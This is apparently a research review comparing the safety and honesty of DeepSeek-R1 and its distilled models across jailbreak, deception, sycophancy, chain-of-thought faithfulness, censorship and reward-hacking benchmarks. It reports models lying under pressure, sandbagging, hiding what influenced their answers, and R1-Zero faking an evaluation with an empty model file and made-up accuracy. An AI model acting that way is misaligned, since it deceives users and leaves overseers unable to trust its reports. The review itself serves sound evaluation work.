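Both models' reasoning was less safe than their answers in every test where Zhou and colleagues scored both. On AIR-Bench, 40.4% of the student's chains of thought were safe, compared with 48.5% of R1's, so R1 led by 8.1 points on reasoning and 5.6 on answers. On the cyberattack requests, the rates were 20.2% for the student and 4.8% for R1, and the student's lead was almost the same as it was on answers. With the code interpreter, the rates were 35.0% for the student and 38.9% for R1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

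On AIR-Bench, R1 reasoned somewhat more safely than the student, as one would expect given that R1's final safety stage rewarded harmless reasoning. But R1 still wrote unsafe reasoning for more than half of the prompts.

The R1 models' reasoning also tends to determine whether they comply. Zhou and colleagues observed that the models refuse a request if they judge it unsafe while reasoning, and comply if they never consider its safety. Under jailbreaks, R1's chain of thought sometimes doesn't mention danger. In other responses, R1 notes the danger but then finds reasons to comply, or simply carries on with what the user asked.

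Zhou and colleagues estimated how much the unsafe answers would help a malicious user by having two reward models rate their helpfulness. They used AIR-Bench prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The 70B student's answers scored higher than Llama 3.3's, and R1's scored higher than V3's, but the student wasn't paired with R1. The reasoning models wrote more detailed and structured answers, and reward models may give higher scores to long, well-organized text, so the scores are limited evidence of real-world harm.

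The phishing conversations do allow that comparison. Here are the skill scores by component, with Llama 3.3 as the grader.

| Model | Persuasion | Rapport | Argumentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| 70B student | 2.31 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.58 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| R1 | 3.78 | 1.86 | 3.03 | 2.89 |

R1's lead over the 70B student is mostly in persuasion and argumentation, and the two are nearly level on building rapport. V3 also scored above the student, though it doesn't reason at length. Distillation made the student slightly better at manipulation than Llama 3.3, but still much worse than R1. When R1 and the student both comply with a harmful request, R1 is probably more dangerous, at least for tasks like this one.

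### All six students in English

Jiang and colleagues tested R1 and all six distilled models on two English sets: 310 plain requests from StrongREJECT and 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of machine-written jailbreaks modeled on tactics from real conversations. They used Llama Guard to judge the responses. These are the safety rates at a temperature of 0.

| Model | StrongREJECT (plain) | WildJailbreak |
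|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% |

On plain harmful requests, R1 scored 29 points higher for safety than the 70B distilled model, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and 65 points higher than the smallest distilled model. Larger distilled models were generally safer, although the 14B model scored below the 8B.

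On the jailbreak prompts, the 70B student scored 4 points above R1, which is within the 8-point margin of error. R1's leads of 6 points over the 32B student and 8 points over the 14B student were also within the margin. Only the three smallest students were clearly less safe than R1, by 13 or 14 points. The 70B result and the near tie that Zhou and colleagues measured on their own jailbreak set are fairly good evidence that the 70B student resists jailbreaks about as poorly as R1 does.

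Every student scored higher on the jailbreak set than on the plain one, but the two sets contain different requests. Those in WildJailbreak may be milder, or may lead a model into writing fiction that Llama Guard rates as safe. The difference between a model's two scores therefore doesn't show how jailbreaks affect its safety, and the scores can only be used to compare models within each set.

R1 had a similar lead on plain requests when each model used its default sampling settings. On the 60-prompt subset, 93.7% of R1's responses were safe, compared with 60.0% of the 70B distilled model's. The gap was wider over five attempts at each request, with R1 giving at least one unsafe response to about 22% of the requests, the 70B model to 67% and the 1.5B distilled model to 88%. On 50 jailbreak prompts, R1 and the 70B model were again close, with 72.4% and 71.6% of responses safe.

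R1's score of 84.7% is high compared with its results elsewhere, and DeepSeek's filter is one possible reason. Jiang and colleagues used the official API's temperature setting for R1 and may have run the model there. They warn that external filters may have raised the scores of two other models, from Google and Moonshot, but give no such warning for R1. The jailbreak results suggest that the filter wasn't fully active, since Jiang and colleagues found 37% unsafe responses from R1, while DeepSeek measured only 4.3% with its filter on. However, the two jailbreak sets differ, and a filter that caught plain requests but missed disguised ones would also produce this pattern.

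Like the 7B student, the other five became much safer when they skipped their reasoning, which may help explain why the students do so badly on plain requests. Without reasoning, the 1.5B student's safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 19.2% to 95.2%, and each of the other five reached 99.7%. On WildJailbreak, the rates rose to between 89.2% and 98.8%. Part of the rise is automatic, because the judge has no reasoning to mark as unsafe. But this can't explain all of it, since more than a third of the final answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe when the models reasoned normally.

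So even the smallest student can refuse almost every plain request in the set, but something in its reasoning usually leads it to comply. Surprisingly, more reasoning also helped. When Jiang and colleagues forced the 70B student to reason well past its usual stopping point, its safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 55.3% to 86.9%, about the same as R1's normal score. The 1.5B student gained much less, rising from 19.2% to 31.0%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought gives the model a chance to reflect on what it has written. They didn't test R1 under these conditions, so it's unclear whether the gap between R1 and the students would close or whether R1's score would rise too.

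### All six students in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark with two parts. In the first, a model answers multiple-choice questions about whether content is risky. In the second, it responds to risky questions, and the team reports a rejection rate, a responsibility rate (for responses that give responsible guidance) and a harm rate. The percentages in their tables imply 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 463 risky ones.

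The team shows R1's scores only in charts, but its printed averages are enough to recover them. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 73.63% over all seven models, and the six students' scores add up to 443.98. R1's accuracy was therefore

$$7 \times 73.63 - 443.98 \approx 71.4\%.$$

The team reports that later safety training raised R1's accuracy by 20.29 points, which matches the gain implied by the averages after that training. The other R1 figures in the table come from the same calculation.

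| Model | Risk identification | Rejection | Responsibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.4% | 59.0% | 47.1% | 7.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.5% | 60.5% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76.5% | 59.4% | 50.8% | 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 81.9% | 59.4% | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.1% | 62.9% | 52.7% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 82.6% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 3.5% |
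| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 0.7% |

R1 was worse than four of its distilled models at identifying risky content, trailing the 70B by 11 points, but it handled risky questions better than any of the distilled models. Its responsibility rate was more than 13 points above the best distilled model's, with a margin of error of about 6 points. R1 gave 3 harmful responses to the 463 questions, compared with 4 from the 32B, 16 from the 70B and 33 from the 1.5B.

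Recognizing a risk in a multiple-choice question is evidently a different skill from declining to create one, and declining matters more to users. R1's higher rejection rate also fits DeepSeek's remark that safety training made R1 refuse some queries in another Chinese test. However, R1's lead over the 32B student in rejections is within the margin of error, and the difference of one harmful response is too small to be meaningful.

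The 70B student rejected 55% of the risky questions, gave harmful responses to 3.5%, and answered the remaining 41% or so without harm. Harm rates on this benchmark are much lower than the unsafe rates on StrongREJECT. The 1.5B student, for example, gave harmful responses to 7% of the Chinese questions, while Llama Guard marked 81% of its StrongREJECT responses as unsafe. The Chinese questions in this part concern discrimination and violations of social values, which a model can often answer harmlessly, whereas StrongREJECT consists of requests for forbidden help.

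Zhang and colleagues also compared each distilled model with an instruct model. The distilled model was less accurate at identifying risk in four of the six pairs. It also had a lower harm rate in four of the six, which is harder to reconcile with the team's conclusion that distillation generally degrades safety. In the smallest pair, the harm rate was 15.8% for the instruct model and 7.1% for the distilled model. Only the 14B and 32B distilled models had higher harm rates than their instruct counterparts, which gave no harmful responses.

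The 70B pair is the only true comparison of a model before and after distillation. In Chinese, the model's accuracy at identifying risk fell from 87.4% to 82.6% after distillation, but its harm rate halved from 6.9% to 3.5%, a drop slightly larger than its margin of 2.9 points. Its rejection and responsibility rates rose by about 3 points each, which could be chance. The team suggests that Llama had seen little Chinese in pre-training and that the distillation data made up for some of this. That is plausible, and if so, the improvement might not carry over to English, where Zhou and colleagues found that the same model mostly got worse after distillation.

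Discrimination was the weakest area. Accuracy at identifying it fell in all six pairs, by 14 points for the 70B and 25 for the 7B. The distilled models rejected only 20% to 28% of risky questions about discrimination, but 81% to 89% of those about violations of values. The benchmark's overall score therefore depends heavily on its mix of question types.

### How much jailbreaks change R1's behavior

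DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 on the 1,120 questions of its in-house test, with and without jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 17.6% to 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek also tested four other companies' models, whose unsafe rates under jailbreak were between 12.1% and 30.4%, although those figures include the effect of any filters the companies use.

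R1's rejection rate also fell under jailbreak, from 5.6% to 1.9%, while every other model's rose. DeepSeek changed the judge's instructions for the jailbreak test so that it would check more closely for signs of manipulation, which complicates the comparison. A stricter judge could explain some of the increase in unsafe responses in every model, but it is unlikely to explain a jump of 61 points in one and 19 in another.

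Without jailbreaks, R1's weakest areas were harmful behavior, such as violence and privacy violations, with 32.5% unsafe responses, and illegal behavior, with 28.9%. V3 had about 17% in both. DeepSeek describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on illegal behavior, which doesn't match its own figures. The two models did about the same on discrimination, at 19.7% and 20.3%. They also did about the same when DeepSeek translated the test into 50 languages, with R1 scoring 74.2% and V3 75.3% on a scale that rewards safe answers most and refusals a little less.

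*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of the plain requests and V3 to 18.0%. Half of the difference came from one category, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful responses to 13 of the 28 requests (46.4%) and V3 to 1 (3.6%). The category is small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance, and it concerns some of the most serious requests in the set. Both models had high rates for misinformation (58.8% for R1 and 50.0% for V3) and the same low rate for harassment (5.3%).

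These 200 requests exclude copyright prompts, which DeepSeek blames for much of R1's poor HarmBench score. The 30.0% rate partly supports DeepSeek's explanation. Copyright prompts make up about a quarter of HarmBench. If R1 failed all of them and 30% of the rest, its unsafe rate would be about 48%, compared with the 65% DeepSeek measured without its filter. The remaining 17 points may come from the different judge or from other prompts that Marjanović and colleagues left out.

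Under jailbreak, R1's rate rose to 72.5% and V3's to 66.0%. Two small chat models that had done much better on plain requests ended up in the same range. Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct went from 0.5% to 73.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model the 8B student was trained from, went from 13.5% to 76.0%. A large difference on plain requests can therefore disappear under attack, as R1's lead over its larger students did in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

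The table adds Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak results for R1 and V3 to these two. It gives the share of responses judged unsafe or harmful.

| Study | R1, plain | R1, jailbreak | V3, plain | V3, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 25.2% | 85.9% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | 30.0% | 72.5% | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | – | 73.9% | – | 84.6% |

The two studies that used plain requests got similar results for each model. The three jailbreak tests differ even on which model is safer. R1 was 50 points worse than V3 in DeepSeek's test, 6 points worse in the second and 11 points better in the third. V3's rate varies most, from 36% to 85%, probably because the three teams used different jailbreaks, and a chat model may resist some styles of attack but not others.

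DeepSeek tested no students, so its 85.9% for R1 is of little use in comparing R1 with them. Zhou and colleagues found a lower figure for the 70B student, 74.6%, but this doesn't show that the student resists jailbreaks better, because R1 scored 73.9% on the same prompts. If the choice of jailbreaks can reverse the order of R1 and V3, it could also create or hide a gap between R1 and a student, and the near ties between R1 and the 70B student come from only two sets of jailbreaks. Running the students on DeepSeek's set would be a useful test, because R1 did worst there.

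### The distilled models among other open models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Huawei, tested 32 open models from thirteen families on five sets of harmful prompts. The R1-Distill family was among the three most vulnerable, along with Mistral-v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. The safest were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3.

R1 was not among the 32 models, so the ranking can't show whether its distilled models are more vulnerable than R1 itself. The ranking also measures the worst case. For each model and each set of prompts, Li and colleagues took the highest attack success rate across several kinds of attack, then averaged these rates over the five sets. A model that is safe in ordinary use but vulnerable to one kind of attack therefore gets a poor score.

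A response counted as safe only if both its reasoning and its answer were safe, which puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. But this rule can't be the main reason the distilled models ranked low, because the three safest models in the study also reason before they answer.

Li and colleagues found that one type of attack succeeded on 58.6% of AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, when used against the 70B student, compared with 7.9% for the model they treat as its base. They name that model as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The two are closely related, so the 51-point gap probably reflects a real loss of safety, but its size doesn't measure the effect of distillation. By contrast, the jailbreaks tested by Zhou and colleagues worked slightly less often on the student than on its true starting checkpoint, so whether distillation made the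 70B model easier to jailbreak seems to depend on the jailbreak.

The family ranked poorly overall, but its members differed. Li and colleagues report results for R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the later distilled model with a different teacher, under two attacks on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. The less effective attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against this model, compared with 16.1% against the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Under the more effective attack, the two models were almost level, at 37.3% and 36.5%. Li and colleagues also found that larger distilled models tended to be more vulnerable, whereas Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for the same family with milder tests.

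## Deception and misleading reasoning

A model can mislead its user even when the request is harmless. Researchers measuring this often combine four behaviors that need separate tests, and a small model's confusion distorts each test differently.

| Behavior | What the evaluator checks | Effect of a small model's confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Being wrong | Whether the answer matches the facts | Adds errors directly |
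| Lying | Whether a statement contradicts a belief the model states elsewhere | Hides lies if the evaluator requires a stable belief, and mimics them if not |
| Leaving out the real cause of an answer | Whether the reasoning admits a hint that changed the answer | Adds random changes of answer with nothing to admit |
| Withholding political information | Whether the model refuses or gives a stock reply | Hides withholding, because a wrong or empty answer counts as an attempt |

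### Errors

The distilled models do worse than ordinary chat models on factual questions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports accuracy on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models that had gone through both SFT and RL, as R1 did, were more accurate than their non-reasoning versions, while models distilled by SFT alone, including DeepSeek's, were less accurate.

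*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) agrees about the distilled models but not about RL. On three other benchmarks, R1 gave more false answers than DeepSeek-V3, and four of the distilled models gave more than instruct models of similar size. The two studies used different questions, which may explain the disagreement.

Neither result is evidence of deception. A student that gives a wrong date may have no better answer to conceal.

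### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. It treats a model's consistent answer to neutral questions as its belief.

Their 1,500 test cases each center on a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first gets a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate the claim, such as a request for a press statement. In most cases, it then answers a neutral question about the claim three times, along with two related questions if the claim is yes-or-no. A language model identifies which version of the claim each response supports, and a program compares these versions. The automatic results matched the team's hand labels in 86.4% of the 150 cases they checked.

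The benchmark covers R1 and the chat model that the 70B distilled model was built from, but none of the distilled models. The last column is calculated from the published rates and leaves out cases where the model evaded the question or had no stable belief.

| Model | Lies | Honest | Neither | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 72% |
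| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.9% | 24.7% | 30.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

The 1B model has by far the lowest lie rate, mostly because it rarely both held a stable belief and took a clear position under pressure. When it did both, it lied about half the time. A low lie rate on MASK would therefore be weak evidence that the 1.5B student is honest.

R1 lied 10.6 points less often than V3, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and about as often as Llama 3.3. These figures don't establish whether the 70B distilled model lies at a similar rate to R1 and Llama 3.3. It started from Llama 3.3 and was trained on R1's outputs, but it was also trained on conversation data from V3, and the results don't show how the three influences combine.

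A distilled model's score from another study cannot fill the gap either, because scores for the same model can differ between studies. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also ran R1 on MASK, without instructing it to deceive, and used a monitor model to label the responses. It reports deception rates of 64.1% and 60.9% under two prompt conditions, around 20 points higher than what Ren and colleagues found for R1.

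### R1 and two students on DeceptionBench

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It introduces DeceptionBench, which it describes as 180 scenarios in five categories, and tests R1 and the 7B and 8B distilled models on it.

The model first answers a neutral prompt, and this answer serves as its stance. It then faces the same issue with a goal or pressure that favors a different answer. GPT-4o judges whether the new chain of thought and the new final answer each agree with the stance. A case counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the stance but the final answer doesn't.

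The paper gives overall rates of 22.2% for the 8B student and 24.6% for the 7B, but shows R1's only in a chart. A table of results by category sets limits on it. Weighted by the number of cases in each category, 87.0% of R1's chains of thought and 60.6% of its answers agreed with its stance. At least the difference between the two must be deceptive:

$$87.0\% - 60.6\% = 26.4\%.$$

The rate also can't exceed 39.4%, the share of answers that departed from the stance. The percentages imply 231 scored cases for R1, 237 for the 7B and 245 for the 8B, all more than the stated 180 scenarios.

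| Model | Answer departs from stance | Reasoning departs from stance | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.5% | 36.3% | 24.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 32.7% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 13.0% | 26.4% to 39.4% |

The distilled 7B and 8B models abandoned their stated stance more often than DeepSeek-R1, by 17 and 12 points respectively, with margins of error of about 9 points. They still look slightly more honest than R1 on the main deception measure because their reasoning often changed along with their answers.

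This could mean that pressure changed what a student concluded, or that it had no settled view in the first place. Ji and colleagues describe a single neutral prompt for each case, without the repeated questions that MASK uses to check a belief, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The judge's instructions also make a high score for R1 more likely. A chain of thought counts as agreeing with the stance if it acknowledges that stance early, even if it later reaches another conclusion. A model that reasons thoroughly will meet this condition more often. In a separate check, GPT-4o classified R1's reasoning as leading naturally to its answer in 97% of cases, so most of the responses counted as deceptive show the change of position in their reasoning. These responses could still mislead someone who reads only the answer.

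The models' ranking also depends on the category. By the same calculation, the 7B student's rate of strategic deception (breaking rules or manipulating information to reach a goal) is between 34% and 61%, and R1's is between 20% and 35%. For sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the 7B student's rate is between 25% and 41%, and R1's is between 50% and 57%. These differences are only suggestive because there are about 60 cases in the first category and 44 in the second. The benchmark doesn't support a general claim that students deceive more or less than R1.

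### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three kinds of test for it. The first checks whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, the second checks whether it adopts the user's stated political or philosophical views, and the third checks for sycophancy in social situations. The first can count guessing as sycophancy, since a model that guessed correctly may change its answer whatever the user says next. Asking the question again without an objection would show how often that happens.

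Measured sycophancy rates can depend heavily on which model judges the responses. In one test in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a DeepSeek judge labeled 6.67% of a small Microsoft model's responses sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. The difference seems to come from hedged answers that neither endorse nor reject a user's false premise.

DeceptionBench has a sycophancy category with up to 60 cases. R1's answers departed from its stance in 16.7% of them, compared with 26.7% for the 8B distilled model and 30.4% for the 7B. These gaps of 10 and 14 points may be due to chance, since their margins of error are about 15 points. R1's reasoning agreed with its stance in every case, so all 10 of its departures count as deceptive. The distilled models' reasoning departed from their stance in 23% and 16% of cases, more than chance would explain. If the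 pattern is real, the distilled models are more easily swayed, while R1 more often answers against a stance that its reasoning still supports.

### Admitting a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they often introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

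In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, with and without a cue. One cue was a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks a particular option is correct. If the model changed its answer to the professor's option, another language model judged whether the response acknowledged the cue's influence. To count, the response had to indicate that the model would otherwise have chosen differently, not merely mention the professor.

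Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions both ways, and the cue changes 200 of its answers to the professor's option. If 118 of those 200 responses admit the influence, the admission rate is

$$\frac{118}{200} = 59\%.$$

(The counts are invented, but 59% is R1's actual rate.) The calculation leaves out the other 800 responses because the cue didn't change the model's answer in them, so there was no influence to report. In some, the model would have chosen the professor's option without the cue, and in the others it chose a different option.

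Dividing by all 1,000 would give 11.8%. A second model that was equally candid but changed only 100 answers would then score 5.9%, and would look half as honest only because it was harder to sway.

Even the correct calculation includes some random answer changes. Chua and Evans found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers without any cue, while the cues changed roughly 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. If 30 of the 200 changes would have happened anyway, a model that mentioned every cue that influenced it could score only 85%. A small, unstable model makes more of these random changes, which lowers its score even if it is just as open about the cues.

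The 70B distilled model acknowledged the professor's influence 48% of the time, compared with 59% for R1, 7% for V3 and almost 0% for the Llama instruct model. When the cue was a black square next to the suggested option, the rates were 9% for the distilled model and 25% for R1. Smaller distilled models tended to be less faithful, though random changes may account for part of this.

These results are fair evidence that the 70B student conceals influences more often than R1 does, though they cover only two cues, and each rate is based only on the minority of questions where the answer changed. The rise from almost zero to 48% is more striking. Fine-tuning on R1-type outputs appears to have taught the model to disclose influences without any RL of its own.

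How often a model admits that a cue influenced its answer depends on the cue as much as on the model. In the same study, R1 admitted being influenced by a long argument for one option 34% of the time, and by a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn 6% of the time (±5). When models changed their answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", almost none acknowledged the reason.

Results from other studies of R1 vary even more, and Young (2026) summarizes several of them in *Lie to Me*. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time across six hint types. Cornish and Rogers gave it 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

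Young's experiment covered 498 questions and 12 open models, including R1 but none of its distilled models. Across the models, keyword searches found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, so anyone who reads only the answers will miss most acknowledgments.

In earlier work, Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 responses and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points. That is more than the 11-point gap between R1 and the 70B student on the professor cue. But Chua and Evans used the same judging method for both models, and found that rewording the judge's instructions shifted all models' rates similarly.

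### Political topics

R1 avoids many questions that are politically sensitive in China. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on such topics, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They removed any prompt that one of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept only the remaining prompts that R1 censored.

R1 skipped its reasoning in all of these cases. In 97.3% of them it gave a stock reply favorable to China, and in the rest it refused. An open refusal makes clear that information is being withheld, but a stock reply presented as an answer can mislead. Under MASK, the omission would not count as a lie in either case.

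The team ran all six students on the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Censored responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.26% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.25% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.15% |

R1's 100% censorship rate results from how the team chose the prompts. But on 2,880 new questions, 30 for each of 96 topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 topics, so prompt selection can't explain much of the gap between R1 and the distilled models. The distilled models weren't included in this second test. When they censored a response, they usually wrote some reasoning first, and most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

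Two other studies found more censorship in the students. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined the 70B student, which they call DeepSeek-R1-70B. Their program prompts a model to list sensitive topics, generates six requests about each, and records a topic as refused if the model declines at least half. The student refused topics such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, all of which Llama-3.3-70B would discuss. Its refusals nearly always came with an empty chain of thought, the same pattern Naseh and colleagues saw in R1. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes this pattern in the 7B student too.

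Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the distilled model refuses to discuss. Their method can show that censorship exists, but not how common it is among ordinary questions. Naseh and colleagues measured how common it is, but on prompts they had chosen based on R1's behavior.

Prompt format may also affect how often the models censor their answers. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 begin its reasoning with a stock phrase, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. A test setup that supplies the start of a distilled model's reasoning could remove censorship in the same way. Neither team checked this, so the safest conclusion is that the distilled models inherited some of R1's censorship but show it much less often.

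A distilled model can also have a low censorship rate and still give inaccurate information. The 1.5B model may answer a question about Chinese history incorrectly, and the test would still count its response as uncensored.

R1 sometimes withholds information after reasoning about it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's chains of thought with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly every topic, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer. Leaving out material it has already produced is closer to deception than refusing to answer. The comparison covers only R1, not its distilled models.

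### Why evidence about R1's strategic deception doesn't carry over

Strategic deception means misleading someone to reach a goal, sometimes over many steps. *LH-Deception* (2025) tests for it with a simulated series of 14 tasks, run 20 times for each model. It includes R1-0528, the later version of R1, but no distilled models. A high rate of deception in R1-0528 would not show that the original R1 behaves the same way, and it would be even weaker evidence about a distilled model with a different base model.

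Sustained deception also takes skill, because the model has to keep track of its goal, what the other party knows and what it has already said. In the phishing conversations described earlier, the 70B student was much less persuasive than R1. A weaker student might attempt the same deception but contradict itself, or lose track of the goal and so seem honest.

The distilled models also didn't go through R1's final RL stage. That stage may have made R1 more deceptive or less, so its absence doesn't show whether they would be more or less deceptive than R1.

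A distilled model's style can hide how it differs from R1. In one response that Naseh and colleagues reproduce, a distilled model introduces itself as DeepSeek-R1 before refusing to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. SFT taught it to write like R1, but only a test on the same scenarios could show whether it would also pursue a hidden goal like R1.

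## Behavior that resembles reward hacking

A model learns to hack a reward by trying things, getting a score and repeating what scored well. DeepSeek never gave the students a score, so they can't have discovered an exploit in its rewards for themselves. (Meta had already chat-trained the 70B student's starting checkpoint, and may have used a reward to do so.)

The distilled models could still have copied exploits. If some of the trajectories they trained on contain tricks that fooled a check, SFT made those tricks more likely. A user would see the same result, such as a program that passes its tests but doesn't work, whether the model learned the trick from SFT or from a reward. The remedy would differ, because the fault in the distilled models would come from their training data rather than a reward.

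### How an exploit could reach a student

An exploit would have to pass through three steps.

1. During RL, the model produces an output that satisfies the check without solving the problem, and training makes similar outputs more likely.
2. DeepSeek keeps only the outputs that its check marks correct. This removes honest mistakes and failed attempts to cheat. A successful exploit stays, because the check can't tell it from a solution.
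3. The student learns to predict every token of the output, including any reasoning that led to the exploit.

Filtering can also concentrate exploits. Suppose a share $c$ of the outputs for a problem are honest solutions and a share $h$ are exploits that pass. The share of exploits among the outputs that remain is

$$\frac{h}{h+c}.$$

If 90% of the attempts at an easy problem are honest solutions and 1% are exploits, exploits make up about 1.1% of the attempts that pass. On a hard problem with 4% honest solutions and 1% exploits, they make up 20%. Hard problems contribute fewer samples, but a larger share of those samples would be exploits.

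DeepSeek's checks left less room for exploits in mathematics than in programming. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that checking the final answer in mathematics leaves little to exploit. A model can still guess correctly or reach the right answer by bad reasoning, however. In programming, code that handles only the tested inputs would pass. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the model could see the tests.

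Some of the samples had no rule-based check. For these, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answer with a reference answer. Under the example prompt, V3 should accept an answer only if both its reasoning and its conclusion match the reference, which should catch many lucky guesses. But a language model can still accept a wrong answer that looks convincing. DeepSeek describes filters for correctness and readability, but none for exploits.

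### Reward hacking in R1's training

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning partly because it had found that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL. It also wanted to avoid spending resources on retraining them.

Reward hacking occurred with the helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. According to DeepSeek, this can happen because a model learns to exploit systematic errors in the reward model, producing responses that score well but that people wouldn't prefer.

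The distilled models can't have copied this behavior, because DeepSeek collected their training data before it used the helpfulness reward in R1's second RL stage. R1 may have kept traces of it.

The checkpoint that generated the distilled models' reasoning samples had already gone through RL with rewards based on answer checks and test cases, so the samples could contain any exploits of those rewards it had learned. DeepSeek reports no such exploits, and its published examples of the samples are ordinary solutions.

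### Tests of R1 and related models

In the best-known test of R1, the model played chess as an agent. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behavior, reported something like specification gaming (meeting the letter of an objective but not its intent) in both R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). This is evidence that R1 can behave this way, but not that its distilled models do.

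Thaman tested 13 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero (which DeepSeek trained by RL alone), on office-like computing tasks. Each model could run commands, write Python and edit files, and had 15 minutes per task. The tasks included cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged records. The prompt gave the locations for the task and the output, and didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Every task had an honest solution. A program searched the logs for six kinds of exploit.

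| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate, standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Exploit rate, harder versions | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Task success | 77.8% | 81.2% |

In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file and made-up accuracy figures.

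The overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero on standard tasks is much larger than chance would explain, with 95% intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman also reports a gap in each type of task, but that breakdown deserves less weight because V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% don't fit the sample sizes described, in which a single exploit would give a rate above 1%.

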